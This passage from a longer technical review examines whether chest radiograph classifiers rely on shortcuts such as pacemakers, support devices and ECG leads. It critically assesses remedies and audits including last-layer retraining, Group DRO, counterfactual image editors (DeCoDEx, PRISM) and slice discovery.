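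The pacemaker result may also have arisen because the network learned little about heart failure from either training set. The appendix lists an AUROC of 0.55 for standard training on the pacemaker-skewed data, barely above chance. If this is the network in the comparison, the unskewed one did no better, and there was little performance for the skew to reduce. It may not be the same network, since for sex the paper gives 0.66 in the text and 0.59 in the appendix without explaining the difference. If both pacemaker networks scored around 0.8, the result would at least rule out a network that detects only pacemakers.

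Patients who have both heart failure and a pacemaker may well have had heart disease for longer than other heart failure patients, so selecting them for the training set changes the examples of the disease as well as the presence of the device. The team acknowledges that its selection could affect performance in ways unrelated to the skew.

A larger dataset would make any effect of the pacemaker skew easier to detect. The skew by age also had no clear effect on the Michigan patients. But in the public archives, with training sets of 7,000 to 16,000, the network trained on unskewed data did better in essentially every redraw. The team could not repeat the pacemaker test there because the archives have no separate label for pacemakers. A later test gets around the shortage of patients by editing pacemakers out of existing images.

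### Training only the last layer

The team also tested a remedy based on transfer learning, which means reusing what a network learned on one task for another. A classifier of this kind has two parts. The encoder, which holds nearly all the adjustable weights, turns an image *X* into a list of 1,024 numbers, or features, written *e*(*X*). The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

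score = σ(**w** · *e*(*X*) + *c*)

Here **w** is the list of weights, *c* is a constant and σ is the function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The method has three steps.

1. Train the whole network to recognize pneumonia, an infection of the lung, on data in which pneumonia is unrelated to the attribute.
2. Freeze the encoder, so that later training cannot change the features, and discard the last layer.
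3. Fit a new last layer to the skewed heart failure data.

Recognizing pacemakers does not help a network predict pneumonia if they are equally common in patients with and without it. Training on pneumonia therefore does not push the encoder to develop a pacemaker feature. Such a feature would help when the last layer is later trained on the skewed data, but that layer can use only the features the encoder already supplies. The team compares this to a doctor who looks for fluid in the lungs when considering either pneumonia or heart failure.

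To separate the effects of the steps, the team trained networks on the skewed data in four ways. Every network started from weights learned on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. The table gives the AUROC for heart failure on the 111 test patients.

| Training before the heart failure task | Layers trained on the skewed data | Age | Sex | BMI | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | All | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
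| CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR | All | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR | Last only | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, then pneumonia in the Michigan cohort | Last only | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

For age, the full method raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. Freezing the encoder accounted for 7 of those 18 points and made a larger difference for BMI. The final 6 points for age may come partly from the unrelated pneumonia labels and partly from additional training on Michigan patients, who were generally sicker than those in the public archives.

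In the pacemaker column, which shows the greatest apparent success, AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.86, and 26 of those 31 points came from earlier training on radiographs. With that scheme, all the layers could still learn the pacemaker from the skewed data. Freezing them added 1 point. The team also trained a network on pneumonia and heart failure at the same time, with no layers frozen, and it reached 0.87 on the pacemaker task. These figures suggest that the original network mostly lacked good features for reading a chest radiograph, and they are weak evidence that the remedy removed a pacemaker shortcut.

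A more direct measure is how well the heart failure score predicts the attribute itself. For age, the AUROC of this prediction was 0.81 with standard training and 0.73 with the full method, so the full method reduced the dependence on age but left much of it. For sex, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.84. The team did not calculate it for pacemakers because too few test patients had one.

### Why the first task matters

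The method works only if the shortcut does not help with the first task. If pneumonia patients were also more likely to have pacemakers, training on pneumonia would favor a feature that detects pacemakers, and freezing the encoder would preserve it. The new last layer could then use the shortcut simply by giving that feature a large weight.

The team tested this with an artificial shortcut, blurring every image slightly at one of two strengths. They could tie the strength to the diagnosis without changing which patients were in the training set, which avoided the selection problem in the pacemaker experiment. When the strength was not tied to the diagnosis, the AUROC for heart failure was 0.82. When the two strengths were easy to tell apart and matched the diagnosis perfectly, the AUROC was 0.53 with standard training and 0.69 with the full method. When they were hard to tell apart, the full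 method recovered the whole loss. A network can recognize a pacemaker about as easily as it can tell the easy pair of blurs apart, so the full method probably would not recover the whole loss for pacemakers.

The team then varied the correlation between blur and pneumonia from −1 to 1. The method tolerated a small correlation, but with a strong one in either direction, its performance on the easy and moderate versions fell close to that of standard training.

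Pneumonia may be a reasonable first task for pacemakers, because doctors implant them for heart rhythm problems. It would be a poor choice for endotracheal tubes or ECG leads, because patients with severe pneumonia often need both. For these devices, a developer might struggle to identify any serious chest finding unrelated to the device, and would have to balance the data by selecting patients. That selection requires device labels, and the method is supposed to work without them.

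Features can still contain information about devices even when the first task is balanced. The Michigan encoder had already been trained on all 14 labels in the public archives, including "Support Devices". The later pneumonia training did not require the encoder to keep device information, but it did not penalize keeping it either, whereas some other training methods do. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained only linear layers on a frozen chest radiograph encoder and still found signs of a drain shortcut. AUROC was slightly higher for images with drains (0.840) than for those without (0.812).

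A developer can also reverse the arrangement by learning the features on skewed data and refitting the last layer on a small balanced set. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this on photographs of skin lesions in which colored patches appeared only beside benign lesions. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64% to 86%, while accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94% to 78%. Some features responded to both the lesion and the patch, and refitting the last layer can't separate the two within a single feature. The same would apply to a feature that responded to both an enlarged heart and a pacemaker lead.

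### Pacemakers in the follow-up study

Jabbour and colleagues (2021) left the natural association between pacemakers and heart failure in place. They trained an encoder on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, froze it, and fitted only the last layer to the physicians' diagnoses, as in the third scheme above. The AUROC for heart failure from the image alone was 0.80.

The team reports that this model "focused on the presence of pacemakers for heart failure" and warns that it may do poorly on patients who have heart failure but no pacemaker. Freezing the encoder therefore did not stop the model from using pacemakers. The evidence comes from heatmaps, which mark the areas of an image that most influenced the score. They do not measure how much the score would change without the device, and the team did not report accuracy separately for patients with and without pacemakers. A pacemaker's leads run into the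 heart, so a bright area over the heart in a heatmap could reflect either the leads or the heart's size.

The model performed about as well at a hospital in Boston as in Michigan, with AUROCs for heart failure of 0.81 and 0.79 respectively when the labels at both sites were based on diagnosis codes and medication. This does not rule out a shortcut, because pacemakers are probably more common in patients with heart failure in Boston too. According to the 2020 paper, a correlation that holds across hospitals may be informative.

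Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians might recognize when a model is using a shortcut and discount its output. A later study with the same first author makes this less likely. Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that biased models in that study misled clinicians even when the models' outputs came with explanations.

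## Support devices and pleural effusion in CheXpert

The Michigan team had too few patients with pacemakers to tell a shortcut from chance. CheXpert has more than 100,000 images with a positive "Support Devices" label, enough to build a training set in which devices correlate with a disease and still test the classifier on all four combinations of device and disease. Researchers at McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, have done this for pleural effusion since 2023. They measured accuracy in each group and used generative models to edit radiographs and see which changes alter a classifier's prediction.

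### How the team built the subsets

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, kept only the CheXpert images labeled healthy or pleural effusion and removed patients with any other disease. Their subset had 2,600 effusion images with a device and 260 without, and 350 healthy images with a device and 3,456 without. Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoDEx*, built a larger version whose training set had 6,653 effusion images with a device and 665 without, and 665 healthy images with a device and 6,653 without. In both versions, about 10 of every 11 images follow the correlation (effusion with a device, or healthy without one), a ratio that Fathi and colleagues round to 90:10.

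Kumar and colleagues (2023) call their dataset "contrived", and label counts show how much such a subset differs from the full CheXpert collection. There, at least 27% of the reports without a positive effusion label have a positive device label. That is about 30,600 reports, the number that would remain even if all 77,028 reports of an effusion also mentioned a device. In the subset used for DeCoDEx, only 9% of the images without an effusion have a device.

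Much of the exaggeration comes from using healthy patients as the comparison group. Many patients without an effusion have edema or a collapsed lung, and these patients often have tubes and lines too, whereas healthy patients seldom do. In *VisualCheXbert* (2021), which compares labels from reports with labels from images, a positive device label in the report multiplied the odds that the image showed no finding by 0.03. A developer who trains on the whole archive would therefore face a weaker correlation than the one behind the results below.

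### Accuracy under standard training

Fathi and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a common type of image network, in the standard way and then measured its accuracy in each group of the test set.

| Group | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion with device | 1,389 | 92.7% |
| Effusion without device | 138 | 75.2% |
| Healthy with device | 138 | 84.9% |
| Healthy without device | 1,389 | 87.0% |

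For the effusion groups, accuracy equals sensitivity, so the network missed 7% of effusions in patients with a device and 25% in patients without one. For the healthy groups, accuracy is 100% minus the false positive rate.

The network must have learned some signs of fluid as well as devices, because it classified most images correctly even in the two groups that contradict the correlation. The team ran the same experiment with an artificial marker, a black dot in the center of most effusion images and few healthy ones. Accuracy fell to 2.2% for effusions without the dot and 8% for healthy images with it, so that network relied almost entirely on the dot.

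Part of the 17.5-point gap between the effusion groups may reflect effusion size. Patients with large effusions are more likely to need a drain or a ventilator, while effusions in patients without devices may be small. *When the Diaphragm Deceives*, a 2026 case report, cites about 200 mL as the volume at which fluid usually begins to blunt the angle beside the diaphragm on an upright image.

Differences in effusion size could account for the whole gap. Suppose a classifier ignores devices and detects 97% of large effusions and 60% of small ones. If 88.4% of effusions are large in patients with devices and 41.1% are large in patients without, its sensitivity is 92.7% in the first group and 75.2% in the second, as in the table. Fathi and colleagues did not grade the effusions, so their data cannot rule this out.

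The patient's position may have the opposite effect, making the measured gap understate the shortcut. Patients with several devices are often lying flat, and the case report cites evidence that images taken in that position can miss up to 500 mL of fluid. An effusion of a given size would then be harder to see in the device group.

The healthy patients provide a check that does not depend on effusion size. A classifier that gives higher scores to patients with a device should produce more false positives among healthy patients who have one. The false positive rate was only slightly higher with a device (15.1%) than without (13.0%). If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width and a device shifts every score by the same amount, a shift large enough to explain that difference would raise sensitivity from 75.2% to about 78%, far short of 92.7%. Under these assumptions, most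 of the sensitivity gap comes from something other than a constant increase in score, and larger effusions are an obvious candidate.

This estimate is rough because, with 138 images, the 95% margin of error for healthy patients with devices is about 6 points either way. The devices may also differ between the two groups. Fathi and colleagues trained a separate network to detect devices, and it found 91.8% of them in effusion patients but only 79.2% in healthy patients. If healthy patients tend to have a single faint wire while effusion patients have a drain and a breathing tube, the bonus would be smaller for the healthy group.

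Dependence was much stronger in an experiment with a single type of device. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, trained networks to detect effusion on CheXpert images. In 87.5% of these images, the patient had either both an effusion and a pacemaker or neither. Accuracy was 0.898 on held-out images with the same correlation and 0.659 on images in which pacemakers and effusions were unrelated. If accuracy within each group was the same in both tests, the network was right for about 98% of the patients who fit the correlation and 34% of those who did not, which is worse than guessing.

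The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. The general "Support Devices" label covers many kinds of device and misses some, whereas Alloula and colleagues used annotations of pacemakers, which look much the same in every patient. They also had fewer training images, because they needed patients for every combination of effusion, pacemaker and sex.

### Group DRO and the trade it made

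In the DeCoDEx training set, the 665 effusions without a device make up 4.5% of the images, so they have little influence on the average penalty that standard training minimizes. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, minimizes the average penalty in whichever group has the highest one:

- Standard training minimizes the mean of ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*) over all images.
- Group DRO minimizes the maximum, over groups *g*, of the mean of ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*) within *g*.

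Here θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its label and ℓ for the penalty. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) treats each combination of label and suspected shortcut as a group, which gives four groups for effusions and devices. Training gives more weight to the groups with high penalties. It requires a device label for every training image, but the finished classifier receives only the image.

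A change to the network can improve one objective and worsen the other, as an invented example shows. Suppose the average penalty is 0.2 for effusions with a device, 0.6 for effusions without one, 0.4 for healthy patients with a device and 0.3 for healthy patients without one. A change lowers the penalty for effusions without a device to 0.5 and raises the penalty for effusions with one to 0.22. The average over the whole training set rises from 0.273 to 0.277, so the change is worse by the standard training objective. It is better by the group DRO objective, because the highest group penalty falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

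Group DRO can fail when a network is large enough to memorize its training images, because every group's training loss then falls almost to zero and no group stands out. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they classified hair color in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both Group DRO and standard training. They then added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents the network from fitting every training image. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with Group DRO but fell to 37.8% with standard training. Average accuracy was 93.5% with Group DRO and 95.8% with standard training.

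The benefit was much smaller with the device dataset. Sensitivity for effusions without a device rose from 75.2% to 83.4%, or about 11 more correct classifications among the 138 patients. Accuracy for healthy patients with a device fell from 84.9% to 77.3%, or about 10 fewer correct classifications. Accuracy was unchanged at 92.7% for effusions with a device and rose to 88.4% for healthy patients without one. Worst-group accuracy improved by 2 points, from 75.2% to 77.3%, and healthy patients with a device became the worst group.

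A lower threshold does not explain the trade, because it would have caused more false alarms in both healthy groups. Memorization could explain it. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell 15.4 points from training to test images for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. If the network had memorized its 665 healthy training images with devices, the penalty for that group would have been low and Group DRO would have given the group little weight, even though the network did poorly on new patients of the same kind.

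A device bonus, where the network scores effusion higher when a device is present, fits the error rates under Group DRO better than those under standard training. With Group DRO, the false positive rate was 22.7% for healthy patients with a device and 11.6% for those without, whereas the two groups had hardly differed under standard training. Sensitivity under Group DRO was still 9.3 points higher with a device. Some of the healthy patients with devices may have abnormalities that their labels miss, which would also produce false positives. But both methods trained the network on the same kinds of patients, so label errors alone do not explain why false positives increased.

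Group DRO's result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. Alloula and colleagues tried various groupings in four datasets, including their pacemaker images. Groups that combined the disease with the suspected shortcut improved performance. Grouping by the shortcut alone generally made it worse, as did grouping by sex or at random. If a developer gives equal weight to images with and without pacemakers, 87.5% of the pacemaker images still show an effusion, so the pacemaker predicts the disease as well as before. Only a grouping that separates healthy pacemaker patients from those with an effusion can change that proportion.

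Errors in the group labels mattered less. Performance declined once more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but it was still better than with standard training when half were wrong. However, Alloula and colleagues assigned these errors at random, and a real report is probably more likely to omit a faint wire than a breathing tube.

Some developers have no device labels. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used a clustering program to form groups from the images and the classifier's predictions. They studied cardiomegaly in CheXpertPlus, a version of CheXpert with more information about each patient. The false positive rate was 6% both over the whole test set and for images with a positive "Support Devices" label, so grouping by that label did not reveal a problem. The rate was 24% in one cluster where pacemakers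 were a defining feature.

That cluster also had unusually high predicted scores, which the program had used to form it, so we should expect some excess false alarms. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations. Bissoto and colleagues showed, as a proof of concept, that using such clusters in training can reduce the biases they reveal.

### Editing the image until the classifier changes its answer

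The Montreal team also used counterfactual images to study what in an image produced a given score, which group accuracies do not show. In the classifier-guided version, a generative model edits a radiograph until a trained classifier's output changes, for instance from effusion to healthy, while altering the rest of the image as little as possible. Comparing the two images shows which changes were enough to alter the classification.

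Kumar and colleagues (2023) built their editor from two generators, one that turns effusion images into healthy ones and one that does the reverse. They trained the generators using a classifier with fixed weights, which checked that each edited image belonged to the target class, and two other networks, which compared the edited images with real ones. They also ran each edited image through the opposite generator and penalized any difference between the result and the original.

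For a classifier with standard training, the editor made images of effusion patients "healthy" by removing the medical devices, and it left the fluid largely unchanged. This shows that the devices affect the classifier's score, because removing them would not change the score of a classifier that ignored them.

An edit that erases the device does not show how much weight the classifier gives to the device compared with the fluid. The editor has to change as little of the image as possible, and a wire covers few pixels, while clearing a large effusion means redrawing the lower part of a lung. The editor could therefore erase the device even if the classifier gives more weight to the fluid, as long as erasing the device is enough to change the classifier's answer. The edits may also include faint changes elsewhere that contribute to the result. A later section covers experiments that edit only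 the device and measure how much the score changes.

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect with a separate device detector, *d*. They defined the Spurious Correlation Latching Score (SCLS) as |*d*(*x*) − *d*(*x*′)|, where *x* is the original image and *x*′ the edited one. The score is near 1 when the edit completely changes the detector's output and near 0 when it leaves the device alone. The average score was 0.76 for the classifier with standard training and 0.22 for one trained with Group DRO. For the Group DRO classifier, the editor changed the lower lungs, where fluid collects, and mostly preserved the devices.

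The detector had an AUROC of only 0.82. If it partly relied on signs of effusion, removing the fluid would lower its score even with every device in place. The Group DRO result suggests that this error is limited, because the editor did change the fluid in that case and the detector's score moved by only 0.22.

These scores suggest that Group DRO reduced the dependence on devices, which is hard to reconcile with the false alarms in the later DeCoDEx experiment. The two papers tested different networks on different subsets. In the 2023 paper, Group DRO improved accuracy in both of the rare groups, but those groups were very small. A fifth of the images went into the test set, so it would have contained about 50 effusions without a device and 70 healthy patients with one.

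### DeCoDEx

Fathi and colleagues designed DeCoDEx to edit the disease without touching the device. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. To edit a radiograph, the program adds noise to it and then removes the noise in many small steps. At each step it estimates what the finished image will look like and calculates a loss for that estimate. It then nudges the image in the direction that lowers the loss:

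L = λ_c · L_class + λ_d · L_det + λ_p · L_perc

- L_class is high when the classifier does not yet assign the image to the target class. If the target is "healthy", this term pushes the image towards whatever the classifier treats as healthy.
- L_det is high when a device detector disagrees with the intended device status. To preserve a pacemaker, the user sets that status to "device present".
- L_perc is high when the edited image no longer resembles the original.

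The three λ values set the relative weight of the terms. If the classifier depends on devices, the first term favors erasing them and the second counteracts this. The easiest remaining way to change the classifier's output is to change the fluid. The user does not have to retrain the classifier or the diffusion model, and can swap in another detector for a different artifact.

The team compared DeCoDEx with the same editor without the detector term, using the classifier with standard training from the table of group accuracies.

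| Measure on the device dataset | Without detector | DeCoDEx |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the classifier's answer | 97% | 89% |
| Edits that left the detector's answer unchanged | 76% | 99% |
| Average change in the classifier's score | 0.377 | 0.529 |
| Average change in the detector's score (SCLS) | 0.201 | 0.068 |
| Average pixel difference from the original | 0.040 | 0.035 |

With the detector term, the program almost always preserved the device, but it failed to change the classifier's answer for 11% of the images. In these images, the classifier may have depended so strongly on the device that no acceptable change to the fluid was enough.

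The column without the detector is more informative about the classifier. Even when nothing protected the device, the edit left the detector's output unchanged for 76% of the images, compared with 26% in the experiment with the artificial dot. The edit therefore usually left the device in place, which fits the modest difference in false alarms between healthy patients with and without devices. The SCLS of 0.201 is also far below the 0.76 from the year before, although both classifiers had standard training on similar data. The score depends on the editor and the detector as well as the classifier, so it is a poor basis for comparing results from different papers.

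Fathi and colleagues describe only one device detector. If it was used both to guide the editing and to compute the SCLS, DeCoDEx's low score is close to guaranteed, because the program was minimizing much the same quantity that the score measures. An editing program can also keep a detector's output unchanged without keeping the device intact, for example by leaving a fragment of a wire. The example images show intact devices, but the paper does not include a count by human readers of how many devices stayed intact.

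DeCoDEx also makes a shortcut harder to notice. Its edited images show changes to the fluid even when the classifier responds strongly to devices, because the detector term keeps the edits from changing the devices. Someone auditing a classifier would learn more about its use of devices from the version without the detector.

### Training on the edited images

Edited images can also add examples to the rare groups. If the editor removes the fluid from an effusion patient's image and leaves the pacemaker, it creates a new image of a healthy patient with a device. Fathi and colleagues added 600 such images to the 14,636 in the training set and retrained both classifiers. In a second run they added 1,600, 90% of them in the rare groups. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same training method without edited images.

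| Training method and images added | Effusion with device | Effusion without device | Healthy with device | Healthy without device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 600 without detector | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Standard, 600 from DeCoDEx | −0.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Standard, 1,600 from DeCoDEx | +0.1 | +1.6 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| Group DRO, 600 without detector | +5.1 | +2.0 | −21.4 | −16.4 |
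| Group DRO, 600 from DeCoDEx | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| Group DRO, 1,600 from DeCoDEx | +0.8 | +3.1 | +2.6 | +1.7 |

The gains from DeCoDEx images in the rare groups are small. One percentage point is between one and two of the 138 patients, and training the same network twice from different starting weights could easily produce a difference of that size. With standard training, the larger batch also lowered accuracy for healthy patients without a device from 87.0% to 82.3%. That is about 65 more false alarms, compared with about 5 more correct answers in the two rare groups combined.

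The combination of Group DRO and 1,600 edited images did best. All four groups improved, and sensitivity reached 86.5% for effusions without a device. But accuracy for healthy patients with a device was 79.9%, still 5 points lower than with standard training and no edited images.

Combining Group DRO with images from the editor without the detector reduced accuracy for healthy patients with a device to 55.9%. When that editor turns a healthy patient into an "effusion" patient by drawing in a device, the training set gains an image of healthy lungs with a device, wrongly labeled as an effusion. Group DRO may make this worse because it gives more weight to groups with a high penalty, such as those with many wrong labels.

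The experiment did not compare the edits with simply repeating real images from the rare groups, so it doesn't show whether the edits added anything beyond repetition. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* for a different shortcut, whether the beam entered from the front or the back. They trained effusion classifiers on data with an artificial correlation between beam direction and effusion, then edited the direction in test images. As the correlation grew stronger, the share of answers that changed after the edit rose from 11% to 47%, while AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

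Adding edited images with the beam direction switched kept the share of changed answers near its original level, but repeating real images from the rare groups did not. The same might hold for devices, but they are small, vary from patient to patient, and are harder to edit cleanly.

### Removing devices with a text prompt

An image editor guided by a classifier inherits the classifier's biases. *PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025), the third system from Montreal, does not use a classifier for guidance. The team turned the CheXpert labels into captions, such as "chest x-ray of a patient showing pleural effusion, cardiomegaly", and used the images and captions to further train Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images from text. To edit a radiograph, PRISM adds noise to it and then removes the noise while following a changed caption, such as one that describes the patient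 as "without medical devices".

PRISM removed wires, pacemakers and an artificial shoulder joint from the 512 × 512 pixel example images. Its edits changed a classifier's device score by an average of 0.845, compared with 0.781 for an older classifier-guided editor. The two figures came from different classifiers, so the difference is weak evidence of which editor is better.

Some edits changed more than the caption specified. In one image PRISM rebuilt the anatomy behind several tubes incorrectly, and in another the patient looked more female after the devices were removed. When prompted to remove cardiomegaly, PRISM also removed the pacemaker but left other tubes and ECG stickers in place. It did not remove the pacemaker when prompted to remove an effusion. The model had evidently learned the association between pacemakers and heart disease from its training images. Editing without a classifier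 can therefore still change features other than the intended one.

Removing devices from images on request is still difficult for newer systems. On BRAX, a Brazilian chest radiograph dataset, Xing and colleagues' image editor produced the intended device status in 73% of cases, as measured by a separate classifier.

Kumar and colleagues then added PRISM's images to the training data of a classifier that predicts effusion, cardiomegaly, support devices and "No Finding". Accuracy for effusion rose from 0.80 to 0.88, much more than any gain from adding DeCoDEx images to standard training. Accuracy for the other three labels rose by 1 to 3 points.

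These overall figures do not show whether the classifier became less dependent on devices. If two thirds of the test patients fit the usual association between devices and effusion, a 12-point gain among them and no gain among the rest would also raise overall accuracy by 8 points. Showing less dependence would have required separate accuracy figures for patients with an effusion but no device and for patients with a device but no effusion.

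The same experiment also revealed a shortcut in the opposite direction. The original classifier still predicted that devices were present after PRISM had removed them from an image. Kumar and colleagues (2025) think the classifier had learned to treat signs of disease as evidence of a device because effusions and devices occur together in the data. Standard training rewards both shortcuts. In the DeCoDEx subset, for instance, 91% of the images with an effusion have a device, so a network could predict the device fairly well from the effusion alone.

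The evidence for this reverse shortcut consists of example images. If the average change of 0.845 in the device score comes from the same classifier, the shortcut cannot have affected most of the edited images, because at most 31% of them could still have scored above 0.5 for devices. PRISM may also have left traces of the devices that the classifier could detect. After retraining on PRISM's images, the classifier correctly labeled the edited images as having no devices, but it may have learned to recognize the marks PRISM leaves when it erases something.

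A device detector with this shortcut would miss devices more often in healthy patients and report absent devices more often in patients with an effusion, which would distort any measurement that depends on it. The detector in the DeCoDEx experiment shows only the first pattern. It missed 21% of the devices in healthy patients and 8% in effusion patients, but its false alarm rate was 11% in both groups. Fainter devices in healthy patients would explain these results better than a detector that responds to fluid.

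## ECG leads and atelectasis

A team at the Technical University of Denmark came across ECG leads as a possible shortcut for atelectasis while investigating why chest radiograph classifiers performed differently for men and women. The experiments on pacemakers and effusions, by contrast, began with a device that the researchers already suspected.

### The unexplained gap between men and women

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) linked gaps in classifier performance between men and women to the share of each sex in the training data. But in some of their experiments, a classifier trained only on one sex still did worse on that sex than on the other. Other researchers suggested that breast tissue makes the lungs behind it harder to see.

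In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested both explanations on CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. For each finding, they trained separate networks on sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women, and tested every network on equal numbers of men and women. Because some patients had more than 80 images and others had one, they used a single image per patient, preferring one that showed the disease.

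For pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, men had the higher AUROC with every training mix, even when all the training images came from women. In CheXpert the pattern was reversed. The ChestX-ray14 result suggests that the training mix is not the whole explanation, since the advantage should otherwise pass from men to women as the share of women rises.

To test the effect of breast tissue, the team cropped the lower two fifths off every image. AUROC fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained. This test is crude because the crop also removes part of the lungs. The reversal between datasets is stronger evidence against an anatomical cause, since anatomy should have much the same effect at both hospitals.

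Weng and colleagues also tested each pneumothorax network on the dataset it had not trained on. Large gaps between men and women appeared only with test images from ChestX-ray14, regardless of the training dataset. Something about those images or their labels apparently favored men, but the team could not identify it.

### How slice discovery works

A slice is a subset of images with something in common. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that recognizes cars in general but does poorly on vintage ones. An evaluator who had labels for vintage cars could measure this directly. Slice discovery searches for such subsets when nobody has labeled them.

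Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, applied the method to pneumothorax and atelectasis classifiers in four steps.

1. Embed the images. They ran each image through the classifier and recorded the features that its last layer uses to calculate the score. An extra layer, trained on the same task, condensed these features to 128 numbers. Images that the classifier treats alike have similar numbers.
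2. Group them. A clustering program sorted the images by these numbers. It handled diseased and healthy images separately, so all the images in a slice had the same label.
3. Rank the slices by error. The team used the Brier score, the average of (*s* − *y*)², where *s* is the classifier's score and *y* is the label, 0 or 1. A healthy patient with a score of 0.9 contributes 0.81, and one with a score of 0.1 contributes 0.01. The ranking allowed for chance, so that a few bad images could not easily make a small slice the worst.
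4. Look at the results. People compared the best and worst slices for each label and tried to work out how they differed.

Here the errors affect the grouping only indirectly. The features determine the score, so images with similar features and the same label will have similar errors. Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, also gives the clustering program the labels and predictions.

### ECG leads in the best and worst slices

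ECG leads seemed much more common in some atelectasis slices than in others. To check, the team picked 100 images at random from the best and worst slices for each label and recorded which ones showed leads, although they were not experts. The typical scores in the table follow from the definition of the Brier score.

| Label | Slice | Typical score | Images with ECG leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No atelectasis | Best | Low | 10% |
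| No atelectasis | Worst | High | 95% |
| Atelectasis | Best | High | 99% |
| Atelectasis | Worst | Low | 50% |

A classifier that gives higher scores to radiographs with leads would produce this pattern. The increase makes the score less accurate for patients without atelectasis, so leads should be common in that group's worst slice. It makes the score more accurate for patients with atelectasis, so leads should be common in that group's best slice. If leads merely hid the lungs, they would be more likely to cause errors under both labels, and would then be common in both worst slices.

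The margin of error for 100 images is at most about 10 percentage points, so chance does not explain the differences. Half of the low-scoring atelectasis images showed leads, which suggests that the classifier also used other features. If it had used only the leads, hardly any of those images would have shown them.

The evidence is still correlational, because images with leads differ from other images in many ways. Patients with leads are more often bedridden, so the classifier could be responding to the view from the front used for such patients, or to the poorly expanded lungs of someone lying flat. In their study of cardiomegaly, Bissoto and colleagues found that the view was among the features most strongly associated with their clusters, and that images taken from the front and from behind were seldom in the same cluster.

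Some of the apparent errors may also be label errors. If radiologists' reports on monitored patients often omit small areas of collapse, the worst slice labeled as without atelectasis would contain many patients who have it, and the classifier's high scores for them would be correct.

The way the team found the leads adds to the uncertainty. In *Slicing Through Bias*, people noticed the leads in the same slices in which they then counted them. Eike Petersen, who co-wrote that paper, also co-wrote *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a paper on software for comparing patient groups, in which the two warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. The difference is too large to have come from choosing the leads this way, but people looking for a difference tend to settle on one they can see. A stronger test would compare images taken from the same direction with and without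 leads, or erase the leads from an image and score it again, as later experiments did with pacemakers.

Olesen and colleagues suggest that ECG leads may explain the gap between men and women in atelectasis. They did not report how often men and women had leads, so this remains untested.

### Tests of the method since 2024

Researchers have since tested slice discovery by planting a shortcut and checking whether the method finds it. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), the test images contained two artificial marks, and the evaluators had labels for only one. Most of the performance loss came from the unlabeled mark, so comparing images with and without the labeled one missed it. Slice discovery revealed this loss without labels for either mark.

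Real devices are harder to find. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) trained pneumothorax classifiers on MIMIC-CXR images chosen so that support devices were more common in patients without pneumothorax, the reverse of the usual association. They then took the ten images most typical of a slice and counted how many belonged to the group that the planted shortcut harmed. On average, 57% did when the program grouped the images by appearance alone, and 64% did when it also used technical information recorded with them. Without any grouping, 47% of the misclassified images showed the device.

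The improvement over inspecting the mistakes is therefore modest, and probably overstated, because the program produced up to five slices in each run and the team reported the one with the highest share. An auditor who did not already know about the shortcut could not have picked that slice. But words such as "tube" and "line" consistently stood out in the radiology reports for the misclassified images, which would have given an auditor a useful clue.

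The presence of support devices in a slice may not explain the classifier's errors there. Two of the clusters Bissoto and colleagues found were rich in support devices, but the classifier detected cardiomegaly in 39% of the affected patients in one and 15% in the other. None of the dataset's annotations explained the difference.

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, object to clustering a network's features. They argue that a network learns to discard details irrelevant to its task, so its features may no longer show the irregularities that cause its errors. They instead group images by the balance of fine and coarse detail. Their objection matters less for shortcuts, because a network that relies on ECG leads has to keep some trace of them in its features.

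### Chest drains and the sex gap

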